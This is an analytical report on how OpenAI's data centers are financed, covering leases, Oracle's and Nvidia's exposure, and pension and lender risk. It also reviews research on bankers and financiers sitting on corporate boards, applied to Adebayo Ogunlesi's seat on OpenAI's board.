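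OpenAI would charge by usage, as a utility does, but without the protections that make a utility safe. It is closer to an independent power plant that sells at the market price, which earns a lot when power is scarce and may fail when it isn't. OpenAI's lease payments stay the same while its usage-based sales rise and fall.

Gizmodo argued that to call intelligence a utility is to tacitly admit that the government will have to subsidize it. That does not really follow, because private utilities get most of their money from customers' bills. A developer that wanted utility status would have to accept price controls and a duty to serve, and Altman proposed neither.

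The data center's owner is much more like a utility than OpenAI is. At Abilene, 15 years of rent from a single large company resembles the income from a pipeline. SB Energy, a data-center and power company that belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank, is trying to sell its shares on the strength of similar long-term income. According to Renaissance Capital, SB Energy's prospectus lists long-term leases with cloud companies and AI developers first among three sources of revenue.

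Investors give up much income for the certainty of a long contract. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what customers pay per year for a megawatt of AI computing, chips included. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building that megawatt costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. A five-year contract at the bottom of the price range may therefore barely repay the construction, and the profit then depends on what the equipment earns afterwards. Sellers accept such prices partly because banks lend far more readily against a five-year contract than a three-month one.

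### OpenAI's commitments and its revenue

OpenAI has promised to spend far more than it takes in. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a July report of more than $665 billion in chip and data-center commitments. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) gave a headline figure of $750 billion in September. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in mid-November, including $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud and about $300 billion for Oracle's. It included contracts at their full stated value, even where that value is a maximum, so the firm commitments are probably smaller.

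OpenAI's spending plans have also grown since the interview. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that by July OpenAI had raised its compute target from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in a presentation to investors. The same presentation lowered OpenAI's expected cash burn to $278 billion, so the company was assuming that sales would grow faster than costs.

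OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled to a full year, was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. AIStockWire's total is more than 14 times that, but the ratio overstates the problem because the payments will stretch over many years and OpenAI has been growing quickly, from revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. A fairer comparison is with the Oracle contract alone, which averages $60 billion a year. At their September pace, OpenAI's sales would not cover that contract, let alone salaries or payments to Microsoft. OpenAI's plans work only if revenue multiplies again within a few years, and until then investors have to make up the difference.

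The $50 billion figure surprised the market. Cape Fear Advisors recounts in an earlier *Adding It Up* article that investors had been circulating a figure of about $70 billion. They had scaled up OpenAI's number to compare it with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does not. When the Financial Times reported the lower figure on October 8, Oracle's shares fell 6 percent that day and those of the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8 percent. Shareholders of OpenAI's suppliers had learned that OpenAI was taking in less money than they had thought, even though it hadn't lost a customer or changed a contract.

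### What OpenAI and Oracle cancelled in Texas

Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported on March 6, five days before Altman's interview with Ogunlesi, that the two companies had scrapped an expansion at Abilene. Talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called the weekend's coverage "false and incorrect".

The two accounts are compatible because Oracle's statement concerned the main campus and the agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI, not the expansion. Oracle (2025) had described the expansion in a September 2025 fact sheet as a "potential" addition of 600 megawatts near the existing campus. After Oracle complained, one of Bloomberg's reporters clarified that the companies were not going ahead with the lease for that addition. Their separate 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track, according to Tom's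 Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).

OpenAI and Oracle therefore abandoned a proposed lease. They did not cancel any of the eight buildings already under way, and OpenAI did not break a contract. The expansion was still large, at half the capacity of the existing campus.

The reason OpenAI didn't expand in Abilene is harder to establish. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding there but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. The Information's *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion in Abilene* partly supports this account, reporting that OpenAI had declined the space several weeks earlier and that Oracle kept planning the expansion for another AI customer before dropping out too. Financing may well have contributed, as Bloomberg's sources thought, but Gizmodo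 went too far in calling it the only cause.

Microsoft took the site three weeks later. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reports that the developer Crusoe will build two buildings there for Microsoft, with a 900-megawatt power plant. The case gives only modest support to investors who believe they could replace a lost tenant, because Crusoe was offering an unbuilt site during a shortage of computing capacity. Owners would be most likely to lose a tenant during a glut, when other landlords would also be looking for tenants.

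### Who bears a shortfall

If OpenAI sold 25 percent fewer tokens than it planned, the owners of the Abilene campus would not be affected at first, because OpenAI would still owe Oracle for the capacity it reserved and Oracle would still owe the rent. OpenAI would have to use up its cash or sell more shares, probably at a lower price. Its existing shareholders would lose, including the OpenAI Foundation and the BlackRock clients who bought shares in March.

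If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would be the next to bear the loss. It would have billions of dollars' worth of chips and up to 15 years of rent to pay, without the customer it had rented the buildings for. It could offer the capacity to others, but probably at lower prices.

The owners of the buildings would lose money only if Oracle stopped paying or persuaded them to accept less rent. As in the worked example, a 25 percent cut in rent would take most of their income. A larger cut would also affect the lenders. They can usually seize and sell the property, but if a campus with $7 billion of debt sold for $5 billion, they would be $2 billion short.

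Pension savers could lose at several of these stages, because pension funds own shares, bonds and infrastructure funds. For most of them, the loss from any one campus would be tiny. If a pension fund with $100 billion had put $100 million into the invented campus, it would expect about $12 million a year before fees, or under $3 million after a 25 percent cut in rent. Losing the whole investment would cost it 0.1 percent of its assets. In many public pension plans, members receive a fixed pension whatever the investments earn, so government employers, and through them taxpayers, would have to cover a shortfall. A general slump in AI would hurt pension savers far more, because it would lower the share prices of several of the largest companies in their funds at once.

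### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

For its newest large project, OpenAI is leasing directly from the landlord instead of through a company like Oracle. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease for space on a campus that SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio, where it will use about 8 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity of the eight buildings at Abilene. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* notes that SB Energy has no data center in operation yet. SB Energy earned about $140 million in the first half of 2026, mostly from renewable energy, and expects its data-center contracts to bring in more than $400 billion.

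A lender might hesitate to finance a landlord without a track record and a tenant without profits, so Nvidia is backing the deal. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that worked on the deal, says in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) that Nvidia will support the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts and be the site's only supplier of AI computing equipment. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, Nvidia will reportedly pay any shortfall in the site's value, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI gives up the lease, nobody else wants the space and SB Energy has to sell. As a hypothetical example, if the guaranteed value were $60 billion and the site sold for $40 billion, Nvidia would owe $20 billion.

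Nvidia has an option to extend its guarantee to the rest of the campus. SiliconANGLE reports that if it doesn't, OpenAI must find another guarantor. This suggests that even after two very large funding rounds, OpenAI's own promise to pay is not enough for the people financing its buildings.

The guarantee protects SB Energy's lenders by moving the risk to Nvidia, which already supplies OpenAI and owns shares in it, and is also putting $1.5 billion into SB Energy. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a major customer and much of the value of its OpenAI shares just as SB Energy asked it to pay. Nvidia could absorb much of the loss, but its shareholders, who include nearly everyone with an index fund, would bear the cost.

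OpenAI also has a stake in its landlord. In January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would invest $500 million in SB Energy, which would build and run a 1.2-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas. As part of the arrangement, SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, or rights to buy shares at a set price, which were worth $5.5 billion by the end of June. W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount and will subtract their cost from its rental revenue over the term of the leases. An investor who looks only at the rent in such a contract will overestimate what the landlord earns.

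### The "backstop" remarks

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she expected a federal "backstop" to guarantee that OpenAI could finance its data centers, according to Gizmodo. A taxpayer-backed guarantee would have made borrowing cheaper, because lenders would not have had to worry much about whether OpenAI found enough customers. In a separate interview, Altman said he thought the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort".

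Both soon backed away from their remarks. Friar said that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said his remark about insurance referred to catastrophes such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI. He may have meant that, but the sentence Gizmodo quotes begins with the size of "AI's economic impact", so listeners had reason to connect it with money.

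The retraction settles what OpenAI was publicly asking for, but not what a government would do if several large companies were about to default at once. Governments have rescued banks and carmakers after saying they wouldn't, usually because they feared the failures would hurt everyone else. As of December 2026, private companies provide the known guarantees for OpenAI's sites, and Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio does much of what Friar had described.

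### The Bank of England's warning and the case for strong tenants

Regulators worry more about how many institutions depend on the same few companies than about any single lease. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026 warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one place more likely to spread. SB Energy's Ohio campus is an example of this circularity, since its tenant and its guarantor are also investors in its landlord.

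The largest technology companies will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank put these companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion after adding leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans to their borrowing. This total covers debts and commitments, and nobody expects the companies to lose all of it. The Bank also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the UK's financial system had been resilient.

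Data-center investors can reasonably answer such warnings by saying that they rely on contracts and strong tenants, not on the popularity of chatbots. Their advisers often make the same point when describing deals. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) calls the Abilene campus "100% long-term leased to a Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant", meaning one of the largest cloud companies.

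However, advisers praise a wide range of tenants this way. In May 2026 SB Energy sold bonds to pay for a smaller data center in Austin. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale, described the data center as fully leased to a "high-quality tenant". Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) quotes the prospectus on what appears to be the same lease, which runs for 15 years, should bring in about $2.5 billion in rent, and has a SoftBank affiliate as the tenant. SoftBank also owns SB Energy, so the landlord and the tenant belong to the same group. The bonds were high-yield, meaning they pay more interest because buyers consider them riskier.

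Oracle is a much stronger tenant than that, but OpenAI accounts for a large part of its future business. Verdict reports that Oracle had $638 billion of contracted sales still to deliver at the end of its last financial year. If most of the OpenAI contract was still outstanding, it made up nearly half of that total. Oracle spent $23.7 billion more that year than its operations brought in, and raised $43 billion of debt.

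Oracle's obligations to landlords have also been rising. As of November 2025, it had agreed to $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, according to Oladimeji's *Oracle Denies OpenAI Data Center Delays* (2025). The figure was $288 billion by August 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). In the three months to that date, Oracle's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $5.4 billion. The gap would have been $16.8 billion without the $11.4 billion that customers had paid in advance.

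On November 23, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI and that Abilene was nearly complete. This helps the campus's owners, because an unfinished campus might never earn its full rent. But the funding only lets Oracle build what OpenAI has ordered, and Oracle presumably has to repay most of it from what OpenAI pays. The owners have a contract with Oracle to protect them if OpenAI runs short of money, but Oracle would also find it hardest to pay then.

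## What studies of financiers on corporate boards have found

A company that has promised to spend far more than it earns will need outside money for years, so a director whose employer provides financing is clearly useful to it. That director could also lead the company into spending that suits the employer. One director's record can't show which effect is stronger, but economists have compared hundreds of companies with and without financiers on their boards. Most of this research is about bankers.

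One hypothesis is that a company benefits from having a banker on its board. A bank that doesn't know a company well will charge it more or refuse to lend. A banker on the board sees the company's accounts and plans, so the bank can lend with more confidence, and other investors may take the banker's presence as a sign that the company is sound. The banker can also watch the managers more closely than an outside lender could. Another hypothesis is that the banker might put the bank's interests first, favoring a loan the company doesn't need or a merger on which the bank would earn a fee.

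Both hypotheses predict that companies with bankers on their boards will borrow more. To tell them apart, researchers look at which companies get the extra money and how those companies do afterwards.

### Which companies have bankers as directors

In *Bankers on Boards*, a 1999 working paper published in a journal in 2001, Kroszner and Strahan examined 430 of the largest American nonfinancial companies as of 1992. Of these, 136 (32 percent) had a commercial banker on the board.

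Kroszner and Strahan found that bankers were more common on the boards of larger, more stable companies with more assets to pledge as security. This is roughly the opposite of what would be expected if bankers mainly joined boards to help companies that struggle to borrow. A company was 5.4 percentage points less likely to have a banker on its board if its share price was one standard deviation more volatile than average. It was 6.0 points more likely to have one if it was one standard deviation larger, and 5.7 points more likely if the proportion of buildings and equipment among its assets was one standard deviation higher. The companies with bankers were already larger and safer before the bankers joined.

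American law helps explain the pattern. If a bank has helped run a borrower that goes bankrupt, a court can move the bank's claims behind those of other creditors or make it pay for their losses. Bankers therefore have reason to avoid the boards of companies that might fail, especially companies that owe their own bank a lot. Among the bankers whose loans Kroszner and Strahan could trace, only 18 percent came from the company's main lender. They estimated that fewer than 6 percent of all the companies had a director from their main lender. In Germany and Japan, where courts had less scope to penalize banks in this way, bankers sat on the boards of most large companies.

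### Whether the extra money goes to companies that need it

In *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2007 manuscript, published in a journal in 2008), Güner, Malmendier and Tate followed 282 large American companies from 1988 to 2001. They first measured how closely each company's investment tracked its cash flow. In their baseline case, an extra dollar of cash flow went with 36 cents more investment, compared with 24 cents when a commercial banker sat on the board. Companies with bankers on their boards could evidently invest without waiting for their own cash to come in, which fits either hypothesis.

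Companies with a commercial banker on the board took loans about $347 million larger than those of otherwise similar companies, a difference equal to 4 to 5 percent of an average company's assets. The increase went mostly to companies that already had easy access to money. When the director's own bank took part in the loan, it was about $911 million larger at those companies, but only $213 million larger at companies that were short of money. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is only suggestive, because a gap that large would turn up about 9 percent of the time even if there were no difference, and the director's bank took part in only 89 of the 1,288 loans.

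Among the companies with easy access to money, those that borrowed from a director's bank had worse investment opportunities than other borrowers. Their return on assets relative to their industry fell by 1.7 percentage points from the year before the loan to the year after, but their risk of default did not rise. The loans therefore benefited the banks but did little for the companies' shareholders.

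The pattern was similar for investment bankers, who arrange mergers and securities sales. When a company with an investment banker on its board announced an acquisition, its shares lost about 1.3 percent relative to the market over five days, compared with 0.3 percent for other buyers. These directors also seemed to get their companies lower fees on bond sales, except when their own bank handled the sale.

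### Separating a director's effect from the reason for the appointment

The main difficulty with such studies is that a company's plans may influence whom it appoints to its board. A company that intends to borrow, for example, may invite a banker to join. OpenAI announced Stargate a week after Ogunlesi joined its board. Comparing its building plans before and after that date would attribute the program to him, although OpenAI and its partners must have been preparing it for some time. More likely, OpenAI appointed him because of those plans.

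To address this, Güner and colleagues compared companies with themselves over time, which was possible because 104 of the 282 boards gained their only banker or lost their last one during the study. This removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as a cautious culture. They also excluded each banker's first two years on the board, when a director hired to arrange a particular loan would have been most active. The effect on investment remained in both tests, though it was smaller. The effect on loan size was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies with themselves.

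The researchers also used a banking crisis to test whether bankers on a board affect investment. Many American banks got into trouble in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so companies filling board seats between 1976 and 1985 had fewer bankers to choose from. Because directors often stay for many years, some of these companies still had fewer bankers in the 1990s, for reasons unrelated to their later need for money. The researchers used the number of remaining directors appointed between 1976 and 1985 to predict how many bankers a board had. The predicted number was related to investment, though the relationship was only weakly significant. As expected, it disappeared when they used directors appointed between 1966 and 1975, before the crisis.

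This is good evidence that bankers on boards change how companies invest, rather than just joining companies that were about to change anyway. It isn't proof because, as the researchers acknowledge, the crisis may have affected companies in ways other than through their boards.

### What German banks did with their seats

*Bankers on the Boards of German Firms* (Dittmann, Maug and Schneider, 2008; journal version 2010) covers 137 large German companies from 1994 to 2005. German banks had traditionally owned shares in the companies they supervised, but they sold most of them during this period, especially after a tax reform made selling cheaper. Their average stake fell from 4.1 percent to 0.4 percent. Bankers still sat on a third of the boards at the end, down from half, so protecting a shareholding could no longer explain most of those seats.

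The researchers used data from Germany's central bank on how much each bank lent to each company. They used a Granger test to check whether having a banker on the board one year helped predict lending the next, after accounting for how much the bank was already lending. The test establishes which came first, but it can mislead if a bank takes a seat because it expects to lend more later.

Banks lent more to a company if they had a seat on its board and less if a rival bank had one. In the most demanding version of the test, only the effect of a rival's seat remained statistically significant. Banks were also more likely to advise on a company's acquisitions if they had a banker on its board, although the companies used one of these banks in only 67 of 4,097 acquisitions.

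Dittmann and colleagues found some evidence that banks with more board seats in an industry also lent more to other companies in that industry, including those where they had no seat. They think the bankers learned about the industry in the boardroom and used that knowledge elsewhere. Ogunlesi's seat on OpenAI's board could similarly teach GIP a great deal about future demand for data centers. That knowledge would be valuable even if GIP never signed a contract with OpenAI, and it would not appear in a list of transactions between the two companies.

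Companies with one more banker on a board of seven had a return on assets 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points lower. Their market value, relative to the book value of their assets, was 2 to 8 percent lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that bankers harm performance, which seems right, because the relationship was not significant when they compared each company with itself over time.

The German results also give the favorable hypothesis some support. Companies in financial difficulty borrowed more from the banks represented on their boards, though a bank may have demanded the seat as a condition of the loan. Several earlier studies found that German banks' influence raised profits, but most compared companies at only one or two points in time, which makes cause and effect even harder to separate.

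### Deals between a company and its director's firm

A loan from a director's bank is a related-party transaction, as a lease from a GIP company would be. Two American studies of such loans seem to disagree. Kroszner and Strahan, in *Throwing Good Money After Bad?*, found that companies borrowing from a bank with a seat on their board got terms similar to those other companies got. But Kracaw and Zenner (1998), whose work Güner and colleagues cite, found that a company's share price tended to fall when it announced a loan from a director's bank.

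Both can be right, because a loan on fair terms can still be too large. Suppose a company borrows $900 million at the market rate for a factory it will hardly use. Checking the interest rate would reveal no problem, but the shareholders would be worse off. Similarly, comparing a GIP lease with other landlords' offers would protect OpenAI from an inflated rent but not from renting more than it needs.

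Kroszner and Strahan contrast their findings with studies of Mexico, Russia and Asia, where insiders misused such connections. They credit American bankers with avoiding conflicts of interest. Those bankers also dealt with listed companies, whose shareholders could sell their shares in response to a loan. OpenAI has no public share price, so outsiders have less chance to object.

### How far the results apply to Ogunlesi

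BlackRock is chiefly an asset manager, so the American studies classify its executives separately from bankers. Güner and colleagues tracked directors from financial companies other than banks, who appeared in 56 percent of their yearly observations, and found that these directors had no measurable effect on investment or borrowing. On the face of it, this reassuring result fits Ogunlesi best.

But the researchers treated these directors as having no conflict of interest. Ogunlesi runs funds that could become OpenAI's landlord, and he shares in some of their profits. In that respect he is more like a banker whose bank is lending to the company. The studies found that conflicted directors had the most influence where their employers had something to sell, so his job title matters less than whether GIP does business with OpenAI or wants to. No direct contract between GIP and OpenAI has come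 to light.

OpenAI also differs from the companies where bankers did the most harm, which had plenty of money and few good uses for it. OpenAI was turning away customers for lack of compute, according to Altman, and has to keep raising money, so it is closer to the companies where a banker's presence made little difference. But nobody yet knows whether all the capacity it has ordered will pay for itself. If demand falls short, OpenAI will look in hindsight like a company that invested too much because money was easy to get.

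A banker would normally avoid the board of a company like OpenAI, which is unprofitable and depends on frequent fundraising. BlackRock faces less of the legal risk that deters bankers. Courts can take away a bank's priority over other creditors in a bankruptcy, but a landlord owed rent usually has no such priority to lose.

Owning shares might reduce the conflict. Kroszner and Strahan suggested that a bank would treat a borrower's shareholders better if it were one of them, and BlackRock's clients do own shares in OpenAI. In Germany, however, banks that owned shares in companies did not generally supervise them more closely than banks that didn't, except perhaps in restraining managers' pay.

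The studies also don't cover companies controlled by a nonprofit, as OpenAI is. They measure directors' performance by profits and share prices, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to consider whether AI benefits everyone. Extra data centers might lower the price of AI for users while losing money for shareholders, and these methods would count that as a failure. The data also end in 2005 and come from large, established companies. The studies give reason to ask whether OpenAI is building too much, but they can't show whether Ogunlesi has added to its spending plans, or by how much.

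### Financiers on the boards of AI developers

Investors commonly sit on the boards of young technology companies. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a legal study of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain that venture capital firms usually insist on a board seat to reduce the risk of their investment. These investors profit mainly when the company's shares rise, so their interests are closer to other shareholders' interests than a lender's or landlord's would be.

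Anthropic had one such director before it listed its shares in November 2026. Its board had seven seats in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Holders of preferred shares, which venture investors usually buy, elected the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. Common shareholders elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, controlled the other four seats and had left one vacant.

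Anthropic's charter gave Razavi's seat little power beyond some say over issuing new shares, although a private agreement with investors may have added more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to keep control after the listing through a special class of share, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI has no board seats that investors fill, but since July 2026 three of the nine directors of its business have been senior financiers.

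| Director | Other employer | Who chose the director | How the employer could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo Ogunlesi, OpenAI | BlackRock and GIP | OpenAI's nonprofit | Rent and fees from data centers; fees on clients' OpenAI shares |
| David Vélez, OpenAI | Nubank | OpenAI's nonprofit | Better terms as a customer |
| Robin Vince, OpenAI | BNY | OpenAI's nonprofit | Better terms as a customer; fees for financial services |
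| Yasmin Razavi, Anthropic (October 2026) | Venture capital | Preferred shareholders | A rise in the value of Anthropic's shares |

Vélez and Vince know the investment business well. *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026) reports that Vélez was a partner at the venture firm Sequoia before he founded Nubank in 2013, and that the bank now has more than 135 million customers. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where he was once chief risk officer. He probably overlapped there with Ogunlesi, a former Goldman director. The overlap is no reason to doubt Vince's judgment, but he would be one of the directors voting on any lease from GIP.

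Dina saw the two appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. Research offers only limited support for choosing bankers for that purpose. Güner and colleagues cite one study in which share prices rose when companies added accounting experts to their audit committees, but not when they added other financial experts. The two bankers also have conflicts of interest, because they are executives of companies that are OpenAI customers, but these conflicts are small compared with Ogunlesi's.

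xAI makes a poor comparison because Elon Musk dominates it and also runs several other companies. Fan and Nguyen devote part of their study to Musk's conflicts of interest. It is unclear whether any of xAI's directors also finance its data centers, so calling Ogunlesi's position unique among AI developers would go too far.

Ogunlesi's role is still unusual, even though many large companies have a financier on the board and many startups have an investor. Razavi openly represented shareholders, whereas OpenAI counts Ogunlesi as independent. His firm can also profit from what OpenAI spends, not just from a rise in its value. When a company overspends on data centers, a venture capitalist who invested in it loses money along with everyone else, but an owner of data centers may profit.

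Anthropic's suppliers have similarly mixed interests, but none of them had a seat on its board in October. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed and could still provide another $10 billion in financing. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares. If suppliers will invest that much without a board seat, OpenAI probably doesn't need to give GIP's chief executive one to attract infrastructure money. The advice he can give is a better argument for his seat.
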